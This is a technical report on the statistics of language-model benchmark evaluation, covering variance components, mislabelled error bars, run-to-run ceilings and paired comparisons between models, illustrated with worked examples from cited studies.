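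Kishore works through a larger case with simulated data, in which three language models grade 120 short texts by learners of English. Each model grades every text five times with each of four wordings of the instructions. Repeated grades from one model and one wording agree at 0.91 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But if another model or wording would have been just as acceptable, the reliability of a single grade is only 0.74. Grading each text five times with the same setup raises this to 0.78. Using one grade from each of the three models raises it to 0.87, with three calls instead of five. Because the data are simulated, these figures illustrate the arithmetic but don't show how real models behave.

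The theory also separates error in the level of a score from error in a ranking. A judge who raises every system's score by the same amount causes error in the level but doesn't affect the ranking, like the earlier scaffold that added 5 points to every model. A judge who is generous only to certain systems causes error in both.

A decision study's predictions apply only to the method used to estimate its variance components. Anand graded MT-Bench once with a general rubric from 0 to 5 and once with the benchmark's own instructions, 10-point scale and reference answers. With 30 questions, reaching a reliability of 0.8 took 18 judges with the general rubric and three with the benchmark's own method.

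### Total evaluation error

Messing applies generalizability theory to language-model evaluations under the name *total evaluation error*. In simplified form, each graded answer is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the item, an effect of the prompt wording, an effect of the judge, interactions between these, and a remainder that changes from run to run. If the evaluation averages over N items, V wordings, J judges and R repeats, the variance of the score is

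Var(score) = σ²_item/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_judge/J + interactions + σ²_run/(N × V × J × R)

The variance of each interaction is divided by the number of combinations the evaluation covers. For example, the variance from judges disagreeing about particular items is divided by N × J. The prompt term applies when prompt wordings are treated as a random factor, and the judge term applies when the claim extends to judges the evaluation didn't use.

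The largest source of variance depends heavily on the benchmark. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark that language models grade, the judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wordings for less than 0.5%. (MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded the work.) On MMLU, which has an answer key, the questions accounted for 72.2%. Spending an evaluation budget on extra prompt wordings for AILuminate would therefore waste most of it.

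*CyclicJudge* (2026) also found that differences between questions are the largest source of variance in a single MT-Bench grade. But when the benchmark score averages over many questions, with one judge and one answer per question, more than 94% of its variance comes from how strict or lenient the judge is.

The usual standard error includes only the variation between items and answers under one judge and one prompt. In Messing's two applications, to safety and political ideology, it was 53% to 70% smaller than the standard error that included the other sources of variation, so the full error bars were about two to three times as long. These figures come from tasks where judges make subjective decisions, so they shouldn't be applied to a mathematics benchmark with an answer key.

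Messing's results also support using decision studies. On MMLU, dividing the model calls based on a pilot roughly halved the error at the same cost. The accuracy figures in the answer key provided an independent check.

Anand objects that Messing treats the item as the object of measurement, which suits text-labelling projects better than benchmarks that rank models. The objection matters for rankings because the framework, as Messing acknowledges, leaves out the interaction between the judge and the model being tested, so it can't detect a judge that favours certain models. The framework is still a good choice for putting an error bar on one model's average score.

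### Why adding items can make an interval fail more often

If a 95% interval omits a source of variance that adding items doesn't reduce, it will contain the true value less often as the benchmark grows.

Suppose a team picks one configuration at random from the population in the worked example, where scores have a standard deviation of 5.1 points across configurations. The team publishes a 95% interval based on the binomial standard error, and readers take it as a claim about the model under any reasonable setup. At a score near 72%, the results would be as follows.

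| Items | Binomial standard error | How often the "95%" interval contains the average over all configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 80% |
| 500 | 2.0 | 53% |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 29% |

The chosen configuration may score 5 points above or below the average across configurations, whether the benchmark has 100 items or 2,000. With few items, the interval is wide enough to include that average anyway, but adding items narrows it around the chosen configuration's result instead of the average, which is what the claim is about.

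Messing demonstrated this with 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, using three judges and five prompt wordings, and took the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. Intervals based on one judge and one wording worked reasonably well with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 pairs they contained the true value only 78% of the time. For intervals that included the variance from judges and prompts, that share stayed at or above 95%. These intervals were slightly too wide for this test because they also allowed for judges and wordings outside the 15 combinations.

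The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard bases its intervals on reruns of the same 89 tasks, so they omit variance from the choice of tasks and the choice of harness. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six harnesses and estimated that the match between a model and a harness adds a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, but after Messing added the missing sources of variance, the intervals of all 16 pairs overlapped. The published intervals are still reasonable for a narrower claim about how these agents perform on these 89 tasks in the leaderboard's own harness.

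### Few levels and hand-picked configurations

The configuration variance is the least certain estimate in the worked example because it comes from only four configurations. If scores across configurations roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from 2.8 to 19 points. Kishore's simulation has the same problem with three models. The variance between their average grades is 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Adding runs or items barely narrows such an interval. The team has to either add configurations or treat the ones it has as fixed and limit the claim to them.

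The calculation also assumes that the configurations are a random sample, but people usually pick them by hand. A team that makes three small edits to the official prompt will underestimate configuration variance, and one that picks extreme configurations will overestimate it. In Liparulo and Pierri's tests, the best and worst of 16 configurations of Gemma 4 26B were 14.4 points apart. Putting only these two into the formula would give a standard deviation of about 10 points, although the standard deviation of all 16 was probably about 4. Drawing configurations at random from a written list avoids both errors.

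### Setups that change the task

One bad prompt can account for much of the measured variance. Messing wrote a fifth prompt for MMLU that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many of the answers were so long that they were cut off. Counting these as wrong would have raised the share of variance related to prompts to 70%. Messing left the prompt out because it broke a rule that all wordings must ask for the same answer format. The exclusion is reasonable, but a team should write such rules, and choose which items to leave out, before it sees the scores.

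Studies can disagree so much about the effect of prompts because they differ in which prompts they count as acceptable. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers to each. Prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, compared with less than 0.5% in Messing's safety test. But one of the ten prompts told the model to act as a highly creative person, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. Because the score measures originality, these instructions change the task. The 36% is therefore evidence of how well people can steer a model with instructions, but little evidence of how much a score depends on arbitrary wording.

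In the same experiment, prompts accounted for only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, while repeated answers to the same prompt accounted for 34%, compared with 11% for originality. Haase and colleagues point out that none of the prompts was designed to change the number of ideas. Variance components are therefore specific to a metric, and a team that reports two metrics has to estimate them separately for each.

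An altered prompt can keep its meaning without being representative of what evaluators would write. Romanou and colleagues had a language model and human annotators check their altered questions, and 99.8% of the cases they judged kept all the crucial information. Yet on six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful typos and spacing changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points on average, while the most harmful rewording lowered it by only 0.4. The 6.5-point drop matters to a company whose customers type carelessly, but the 0.4-point drop is much closer to the right figure for a lab that wants to know how much its score depends on the exact wording of a clean prompt.

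A change of setup sometimes reveals a real difference in the thing being measured. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied scores for how well a language model can describe the "features" that researchers find inside another model. The scores changed a lot when they used a different collection of texts for testing. A feature that responds to computer code should score differently on code than on encyclopedia articles, so part of this variance isn't error. But scores also disagreed between two similar collections of general web text, which is much harder to explain as a real difference. Van der Ben and colleagues varied each setup choice in a separate experiment, so their results can't show whether the choices interact.

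Finally, a bias that every configuration shares doesn't appear in any variance component. Kishore built one into the simulated grades by making all three models reward longer texts. The grades remained highly reliable, and they agreed with human graders at least as well as the humans agreed with each other. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human grades with the length of each text.

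## How standard deviations are mislabelled, and how to detect it

A paper usually prints a single number after the "±", and readers rely on its label to know which kind of variation it describes. A correctly calculated number can still mislead them if the label is wrong. The table lists six such mistakes.

| What the team calculated | What the paper calls it | What readers wrongly conclude | Correct label |
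|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across prompts, harnesses or models | Run-to-run noise | Rerunning one setup would change its score this much | Standard deviation across configurations (or models) |
| Standard error of the mean of several runs | Standard deviation | Single runs hardly differ | Standard error of the mean, with the number of runs |
| Standard deviation across items or sub-benchmarks | Uncertainty of the average score | The average is very imprecise | Standard deviation across items or sub-benchmarks |
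| Interval that counts every run of an item as a new item | 95% confidence interval | The score would hardly change on similar items | None, because the team has to recalculate the interval |
| Standard deviation across repeated gradings of the same answers | Variation between repeated runs | The model performs very consistently | Standard deviation across regradings |
| Standard deviation across training seeds or checkpoints | Evaluation noise | Retesting one model would change its score this much | Standard deviation across trained models or checkpoints |

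### Setups and seeds

In the earlier example with 20 runs of four configurations, the standard deviation was 1.6 points across reruns of one configuration and 4.8 points across all 20 scores. A developer who mistook the 4.8 for run-to-run noise could dismiss a real 4-point improvement as luck. Clear published cases of this mistake are hard to find, partly because spotting it requires knowing what the team changed between runs.

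The word "seed" makes standard deviations easier to mislabel. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so its effect depends on what the program generates at random. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), which studies groups of agents that work on tasks together, each seed draws new tasks, a new distribution of facts among the agents, and a new network or game. The models always pick the most likely token, without random sampling, so any spread between seeds comes mostly from the different tasks and networks.

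The paper explains this in its methods, but someone who sees only "mean over 5 seeds" beside a table could easily assume that the team ran the same test five times.

### Standard deviation and standard error

With five runs, the standard deviation is 2.2 times the standard error of the mean, and with 30 runs it is 5.5 times. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for authors in engineering and computer science, lists the two among the quantities that beginners often confuse.

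Sometimes a paper's text and formula describe different quantities. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025) tested tools that use language models to collect data from 200 scientific papers. It split the papers into four sets of 50, scored each tool on every set, and said it used "the metric standard deviations" to estimate error bars. The formula that follows divides the standard deviation by √4, so the bars are standard errors.

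The calculation is a reasonable estimate of how much the score would change with another 200 papers. But a reader who skips the formula will think the bars show how much the four sets differed, which is twice the length of the bars. Because there are only four sets, a 95% interval would extend 3.18 times the length of the bar on each side. The bars also don't isolate the variation between reruns of a tool on the same papers.

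Readers can sometimes detect a mislabelled standard error from how it changes with the number of runs. If it includes only independent run-to-run noise, it should fall by 42% between one run and three, because 1/√3 is 0.58. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues describe the standard error in their mathematics test as falling "roughly with a 1/√R law", but it fell by only the 5% mentioned earlier. Most of it must therefore come from something that repeating the runs doesn't average out, probably the differences between problems.

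### Items and sub-benchmarks

When a model gets 70% of its items right, the individual results (each 0 or 1) have a standard deviation of 46 points. Few people would mistake "70 ± 46" for the precision of the score. The standard deviation across subject averages is easier to mistake for it because its size looks plausible.

In the same mathematics test, Grok-4 averaged 78.7% across seven areas, with a standard deviation of 12.0 points. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues correctly label this as variation across areas, which is useful for judging how uneven the model's abilities are. If someone copied it into a leaderboard as "78.7 ± 12.0", readers would expect some reruns to score about 67%, even though the models' accuracy moved by only 2 to 3 points between runs. Dividing 12.0 by √7 gives 4.5 points, which would be the standard error for a claim about other areas of mathematics if the test's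 builders had drawn the seven at random. It doesn't measure variation between runs either.

A related mistake is to use variation between items as the noise in a before-and-after test. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) measured how often AI search engines cite particular websites. For 200 questions about running gear, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of SearchGPT's citations, with a 95% interval from 5.5% to 12.5%. The interval comes from a *bootstrap*, which recalculates a figure many times from random resamples of the data. A bootstrap normally resamples the responses, so the interval includes the differences between questions and suits a claim about similar questions.

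But Sielinski treats intervals 5 to 7 points wide as the "noise floor" and concludes that, without repeated samples and a statistical test, nobody can safely credit a gain of that size or less to a change in the website. If a website owner sent the same 200 questions before and after a change, the differences between questions would largely cancel out, so a smaller gain could easily be real. Sielinski sent the same questions every day for nine days, so his data could provide a better estimate of the noise in such a test.

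### Runs counted as extra items

Zhou and colleagues showed that pooled intervals can be about half as wide as they should be for similar problems. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues use the same calculation in their main results, which give Grok-4's accuracy as "79.7%, 95% CI [74.9%, 83.8%]".

A reader can work out the sample size behind such an interval. If h is half its width, as a proportion, then

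n ≈ 3.84 × p(1−p) / h².

Here p is 0.797 and h is 0.0445, so n is about 314. The benchmark has only 105 problems, so the team evidently counted its three runs as 315 different problems.

Grok-4 changed its answer on about 10% of the problems. If it gave both correct and incorrect answers to each of these, the formulas from the section on repeated runs give a margin of about ±7.1 points for accuracy on similar problems and ±2.0 points for accuracy on these exact ones. The published margin of about ±4.4 points is wrong for both. The mistake affects only the intervals printed beside the accuracies, because the team's regression for comparing models accounts for repeated attempts at the same problem.

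Pooling trials across seeds is correct when each seed uses new items. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), which measures how reliably agents choose tools, pools 200 trials from each of five seeds and computes one interval from all 1,000. Each seed generates a separate set of trials, so the trials can be treated as independent.

### Regrading and rerunning

Suppose a team saves one set of answers and has a judge grade it five times. The standard deviation of the five scores leaves out all variation in the answers. If the grader is a program that checks for an exact match, the standard deviation will be zero, however much the model's answers vary from run to run.

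Published cases of teams calling such regradings "runs" are hard to find. *Rollout Cards* (2026) shows how to avoid the mistake. It applies different scoring rules to agent outputs that other teams had already released, calls this regrading, and reports the exact changes in score without error bars, because nothing in the process was random.

The opposite mistake is to attribute the variation between complete reruns to the grader alone. Vaghasiya and colleagues do this in the methods section of their LiveMCPBench audit, where they describe the gap between the highest and lowest scores as variation "attributable solely to evaluation stochasticity". But the agent also attempted every task again in each of the 23 runs. Elsewhere, they correctly attribute the spread to both the agent and the grading.

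### Training seeds and checkpoints

Training a language model starts from random numbers, so training the same model twice with different seeds would produce two slightly different models. Their scores would differ even if testing involved no randomness.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, measured this by training ten models with 7 billion parameters each. The models had the same training data in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. Madaan and colleagues call the spread of the ten scores "seed variance", although they define it as a standard deviation. It was 0.57 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 2.15 points on COPA, which has only 100 questions. (The actual variance on MMLU would be 0.57², or about 0.32.)

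On MMLU, each model's answer was the option to which it gave the highest probability, with no random sampling. Retesting one of the ten models should therefore give almost exactly the same score. It would be wrong to report the 0.57 as the rerun noise of a finished model, because that variation can't occur when the model stays the same.

Madaan and colleagues recommend using seed variance when a developer trains one model on each of two datasets and needs to know whether the better score could be due to luck in training. On most benchmarks, seed variance was well below the usual 95% margin for a single model. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, it was 0.21 points, compared with a margin of 0.93.

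Other papers have blurred the distinction. Sielinski writes that in Madaan and colleagues' work "the only source of variability is the model's stochastic generation", which mislabels differences between trained models as rerun noise. The error is in a review of earlier research and doesn't affect Sielinski's results. *MARO* (2026), a paper about answering questions from Korean policy reports, describes seed variance accurately but mentions the same work under the heading "Run-to-run variance". *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) uses "evaluation variance" for differences between seeds at a given amount of training data, though in its field, Bayesian deep learning, a new seed normally means retraining the model.

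Training several large models to measure this variation is expensive, so *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a cheaper measure based on *checkpoints*, the copies of a model saved during training. It defines "noise" as the standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores divided by their average. In one model with a billion parameters, the last 30 checkpoints differed by up to 1.7 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

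To test checkpoint noise as a measure, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with more variation between checkpoints also had more variation between the separately trained models, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Checkpoint noise is therefore a good way to identify benchmarks that are unreliable for comparing training methods. But a strong correlation doesn't mean that the two kinds of variation are equally large.

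Checkpoint scores can also differ because the model is still improving. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which tests tools for finding features inside language models, warns that some of the variation between its checkpoints is real progress. Heineman and colleagues divide the standard deviation by the average score, so readers need to multiply their figure by that average before comparing it with an ordinary standard deviation. For example, noise of 2% at an average score of 40% is 0.8 percentage points.

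### A ceiling on run-to-run variation

Readers can catch some of these mistakes using only the score, the number of items N and the standard deviation. Suppose the model gets item i right with probability pᵢ, and its results on different items are independent within a run. The variance of the score between runs is then the average of pᵢ(1−pᵢ) divided by N, as in the section on repeated runs.

Let p be the average of the pᵢ, which is the model's expected score. The average of pᵢ² equals p² plus the variance of pᵢ between items. This gives

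average of pᵢ(1−pᵢ) = p(1−p) − variance of pᵢ between items.

A variance can't be negative, so the left side is at most p(1−p). Therefore

run-to-run standard deviation ≤ √(p(1−p)/N).

The right side is the binomial standard error from earlier, used here as an upper limit. Run-to-run variation reaches this limit only if every item is equally hard for the model. The limit also holds if items can earn partial credit between 0 and 1. If each run averages k independent attempts at every item, the limit falls by a factor of √k.

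If the "72 ± 5" from the start of the report came from a benchmark of 500 questions, the ceiling would be 2.0 points, so the 5 couldn't be the run-to-run standard deviation of independent items. With 81 questions, the ceiling would be 5.0 points, so the label could be correct. The ceiling for Grok-4's 78.7% on 105 problems is 4.0 points, so a reader who saw "78.7 ± 12.0" could rule out run-to-run noise.

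If a standard deviation across runs is clearly above the ceiling, something affected many items in the same run. The team may have changed the prompt or the judge, or a slow server may have caused many failures at once. How far above the ceiling it must be depends on the number of runs. If scores are roughly normal and the true standard deviation equals the ceiling, the measured one will exceed the following multiples of the ceiling about 5% of the time.

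| Number of runs | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 1.37 |
| 23 | 1.24 |

A standard deviation below the ceiling does not prove that the variation is rerun noise. Across Madaan and colleagues' ten models, the standard deviation on MMLU was 0.57 points, above the ceiling of 0.37. The check correctly indicates that something besides independent item results varied, in this case the model. But on HellaSwag, the standard deviation across the ten models was 0.21 points, well below the ceiling of 0.46. If a paper had presented the 0.21 as rerun noise, the check would not have detected the mistake.

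The binomial ceiling allows for much more randomness than most benchmarks have. Models trained in the same way tend to get the same easy items right and the same hard ones wrong, so different models can have close scores. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) calls the binomial level a "floor" in its study of training seeds, but on three of its benchmarks the measured noise was about 0.20, below the supposed floor of 0.32.

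### What the LiveMCPBench runs can show

For Vaghasiya and colleagues' 23 runs, the ceiling is √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points. The measured standard deviation is higher, at 5.4 points, which suggests that something varied between whole runs. But the evidence is weak. If the true standard deviation were 4.7, a set of 23 runs would produce a value of 5.4 or more about 15% of the time. The measured value would have to be at least 5.9 to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 4.2 to 7.6 points, which includes the ceiling.

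However, 4.7 is the right comparison only if all 95 tasks are equally hard, which is very unlikely. If the agent's chances of success on the different tasks had a standard deviation of 18 points, independent results would produce a run-to-run standard deviation of only about 4.35, and the measured 5.4 would be just significant. On most benchmarks the spread across tasks is wider than 18 points. On Zhou and colleagues' LeetCode problems, differences in difficulty accounted for about three quarters of p(1−p) for the median model. So the LiveMCPBench runs probably shared some source of variation, but the 23 total scores can't confirm it. Per-task results would allow a much stronger test, because they show how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

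The judge is a likely source of variation between runs. It writes a new list of key points for each task in every run, so the same behaviour can pass in one run and fail in the next. It uses the human annotators' steps only if it fails to produce a list.

But each task has its own list of criteria. If the lists vary independently, strict criteria on one task will tend to balance lenient ones on another, and the standard deviation of the total score will stay within the ceiling. Regenerated criteria can explain a standard deviation above the ceiling only if they are stricter across many tasks in the same run. That could happen if the provider changed the judge model between runs. An overloaded tool server could have a similar effect without involving the judge.

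Vaghasiya and colleagues describe an experiment that would isolate the judge's effect on scores. A team would save one set of the agent's attempts and grade it repeatedly, first with fixed criteria and then with regenerated ones. The difference in variance between the two sets of grades would show how much the regenerated criteria contribute. The team would also check whether regenerating the criteria shifts whole runs by comparing the spread of total scores with the spread expected if each task's score changed independently.

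Consistent grading could still be wrong. Human experts who checked the agent's work disagreed with the official verdict on 29 of the 95 tasks.

### How often papers report and explain their error bars

Error bars used to be rare in machine learning. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) found the phrase "confidence interval" in only 11 of the 194 papers at ICLR 2017. A review, *NIPS* (2018), found that none of the papers with confidence intervals gave a derivation or reference for the method. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that authors judged error bars not applicable to their results in 36% of papers at NeurIPS 2019. NeurIPS now asks authors, in its checklist, to make clear whether a bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error.

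Papers that introduce language-model benchmarks still rarely use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 such papers from leading conferences up to 2024, and only 16.0% did so. Reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately across the whole questionnaire, so the exact figure depends somewhat on their judgement.

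Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, found that the share of text-generation papers that used statistical inference, such as significance tests or confidence intervals, fell from 32.6% in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024. The paper gives no sample size for these percentages, so it is hard to judge whether the fall is more than chance. The percentages are still good evidence that most of these papers used no such methods.

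Reporting has improved much more in graph learning, which trains models on networks such as molecules or social connections. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. The share of papers that give standard deviations for more than 30% of their extracted results rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since. These shares can't be compared directly with Bean and colleagues' 16.0%, which covers a different kind of paper and a wider range of statistical methods. Many graph models are also small enough to train several times, so their standard deviations often describe variation across training seeds or data splits.

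Readers can't always interpret a standard deviation reported in a table. To test whether results differed significantly, Ritzert needed the number of repetitions behind each standard deviation. This number was "often hidden somewhere in the appendix with highly variable formulations", and finding it took a more capable language model than extracting the scores did. Where no count was available, Ritzert assumed four runs. The tests also treat every reported measure of spread as a standard deviation. If a paper actually printed the standard error of four runs, the tests would use half the actual standard deviation, making the results appear more consistent than they were.

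None of these surveys checks whether authors labelled their error bars correctly, and a search found no measured rate of mislabelling. The claim that papers "often" mislabel standard deviations therefore rests on individual examples, which show how the mistakes happen but not how common they are.

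## Judging whether one model beats another

A table gives model A 74% and model B 71%. Someone who wants to know whether A is really better can check four things, in this order:

1. Did the two configurations match? That includes the prompt, harness, token budget, time limit and grader.
2. Did both models answer the same items?
3. How large is the difference on those items, compared with its standard error?
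4. Does A still lead under another reasonable setup?

The first two checks come before the others because a mismatch in either can make a difference in scores meaningless, however precise it looks. Small mismatches in the items are easy to fix. Labs that dropped different tasks from SWE-bench Verified can still compare their models on the tasks they all kept, if they publish per-task results. Miller notes that a comparison is still valid if two models answered different random samples of questions, but it is less precise.

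### The paired difference

A *paired comparison* uses the difference between two models' scores on each shared item. For example, if models A and B each answered the same 500 questions once, the comparison uses 500 differences, one per question.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 330 | 40 | 370 |
| A wrong | 25 | 105 | 130 |
| Total | 355 | 145 | 500 |

A's lead comes entirely from the 65 questions that only one model got right. It is (40 − 25)/500, or 3.0 points. On each question, A's result minus B's is 1, −1 or 0. If a is the share of questions that only A got right (0.08) and b the share that only B got right (0.05), the variance of this difference is

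a + b − (a − b)² = 0.129.

The standard error of the lead is √(0.129/500), or 1.6 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points, so the lead just misses the usual threshold for significance.

A reader who has only the two totals might treat them as independent and add their variances. That gives 0.74 × 0.26 + 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.398 and a standard error of 2.8 points. This is too large because the models tend to find the same questions hard, and the correct formula subtracts what they share:

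Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

An unpaired comparison would need about 1,540 questions to be as precise as the paired one is with 500. Pairing requires no extra work beyond keeping the results for each question.

Those results are often unpublished. Wang made more than 100,000 pairwise comparisons of models across many benchmarks and found that when two models have similar scores, the paired standard error is usually close to the binomial standard error of one of them. Here that would be 2.0 points, which is much nearer to 1.6 than 2.8 is. This rule of thumb works less well on multiple-choice tests where the models are close to guessing.

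The same variance shows how many questions a comparison needs. From Miller's formula, an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of δ at the 5% significance level takes

n = 7.85 × Var(A − B) / δ².

With a variance of 0.129, detecting a 3-point lead takes about 1,130 questions. Miller's example gives 969, but the correct answer for that example is about 730. Miller assumes that each model's question scores have a variance of 1/12 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference, Var(A − B), is then 1/12, but Miller uses 1/9.

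### Related items

The calculation behind the 1.6 points treats the questions as independent. But questions about the same passage, or translations of the same question, form a *cluster*, and a model that does well on one of them will often do well on the rest. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*. To calculate the clustered standard error of a lead, an evaluator subtracts the average lead from the difference between the two models' scores on each question, then adds up the results within each cluster. The evaluator squares each cluster's total, adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum and divides by the number of questions.

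If the items in a cluster are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. Positively correlated deviations add up instead, which makes the standard error larger. Suppose the 500 questions came from 100 passages with five questions each, and the differences within a passage had a correlation of 0.3. The variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the standard error would rise from 1.6 to 2.4 points.

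The size of the correction varies by benchmark. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, clustering raised Miller's standard error for a single model from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

Repeated answers to one input also form a cluster. In an engineering post, the job-search company Indeed tested several ways of bootstrapping them on simulated data with 200 inputs and five runs of each. Resampling whole inputs, with all their runs, gave 95% intervals that contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time. Resampling the runs within each input as well made the intervals too wide, and they contained the true accuracy 98.9% of the time. Taking the majority answer for each input gave intervals that never contained it, because a majority vote is more accurate than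 a single answer and so its accuracy is a different quantity. To compare two models, an evaluator can resample whole inputs, keeping all of both models' answers to each input together.

### Small benchmarks

These intervals all rely on the *central limit theorem*, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. With few items, the approximation can be poor. For example, if a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the binomial formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval of 100% to 100%.

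In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracies. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals had the same problem. Clustered standard errors and the usual paired intervals also failed when there was little data.

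For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the *Wilson interval*, which standard software includes, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, both intervals run from about 84% to 100%. For paired or clustered results, they recommend Bayesian models. Their main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because the true accuracies were drawn from the same distribution that those methods assume. But when they tested other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones.

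In a paired comparison, the number of items the models disagree on matters most. Suppose that on a 30-problem benchmark, A alone solves four problems and B alone solves none. The normal approximation gives A a lead of 13.3 points with a p-value of 0.03. The *sign test* calculates the probability that a fair coin would split the four disagreements at least this unevenly, which is 0.125. With fewer than six disagreements, no lead can be significant at the 5% level under this test. For the 500-question example, the sign test gives a p-value of about 0.08.

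### Why repetition helps a comparison more than a score

In Zhou and colleagues' LeetCode test, even unlimited reruns would narrow the interval for one model's score by at most 23%. The October 2026 version of Wang's paper seems to conflict with this. It reports that in paired comparisons, run-to-run noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of items, so averaging over repeated answers can reduce the total noise a lot.

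When models A and B answer the same questions, a hard question lowers both scores, so most of its effect disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. The random changes in the two models' answers don't cancel because they are independent, so their variances add.

In the example with 500 questions, suppose repeated runs show a within-item variance of 0.05 for each model. A's score has a variance of 0.192 per question, of which 0.05 comes from its answers changing between runs and 0.142 from differences between questions. A's lead has a variance of 0.129 per question, of which 0.10 comes from both models' answers changing between runs and only 0.029 from differences between questions.

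| Runs of each model | Standard error of A's score | Standard error of A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1.70 | 0.83 |
| No limit | 1.69 | 0.76 |

Five runs barely improve A's score as an estimate of its performance on similar questions. But if the lead stayed at 3.0 points, five runs would make that uncertain lead clear.

Wang's real examples look similar. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, a typical pair of models scoring around 50% would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

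The gain from repeated runs depends on how similar the models are and how much their answers vary. If A and B are good at different kinds of question, the choice of questions matters more. Temperature matters too. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that run-to-run noise was larger than noise from the choice of questions at a temperature of 0.8, but smaller at 0.2. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, which is another reason they found little benefit from repetition. All of Wang's data come from tests that mark answers right or wrong, and the analysis doesn't correct for clusters.

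Averaging many answers per question can also make a trivial difference between models statistically significant. Wang imagines 100 true/false questions, on each of which model A has a 60% chance of answering correctly and model B has a 61% chance. Enough repeated runs will show that B is better. But both models would score 100% if they could answer each question many times and submit their most common answer.

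### When the setups differ

Now suppose A ran in its maker's harness, which adds 2 points to any model's score, and B ran in a standard one. In a shared harness, A's lead would be 1.0 point rather than 3.0. The table shows the interval the team would typically get from the mismatched setups.

| Items | Runs of each model | 95% interval for A's lead | Contains the true lead of 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
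| 500 | 1 | −0.1 to 6.1 | Yes |
| 500 | No limit | 1.5 to 4.5 | No |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.4 to 4.6 | No |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.3 to 3.7 | No |

If two models were run in different harnesses and that difference leads a team to the wrong answer, more data makes the team more confident in it. Running both models in the same harness solves this problem and may take only one more run.

A reader who can't rerun the evaluations may know only roughly how much the harness affects the lead. If changing the harness typically shifts the lead by 2 points in either direction, the standard error rises from 1.6 to √(1.6² + 2²), or 2.6 points. Adding items or runs can't bring it below 2.0, so a lead of less than about 3.9 points would remain uncertain. Anthropic's advice to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points follows the same logic.

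Two points may even be too low for agents, because a lead depends on how well each of the two models suits the harness. Messing estimates this effect at 3.5 points per model on Terminal-Bench 2.0. If the two effects are independent, the lead would vary between harnesses by about 5 points.

### Setups that reverse the ranking

Testing both models in the same setup removes any setup effect that is equal for both, but not one that differs between them. In an example from the Indeed post, several small models answered the 1,351 mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, five times when asked to reason step by step and five times when asked for a direct answer.

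| | Step-by-step reasoning | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.9% | 36.2% |
| Gemma's lead | +10.3 | −5.2 |

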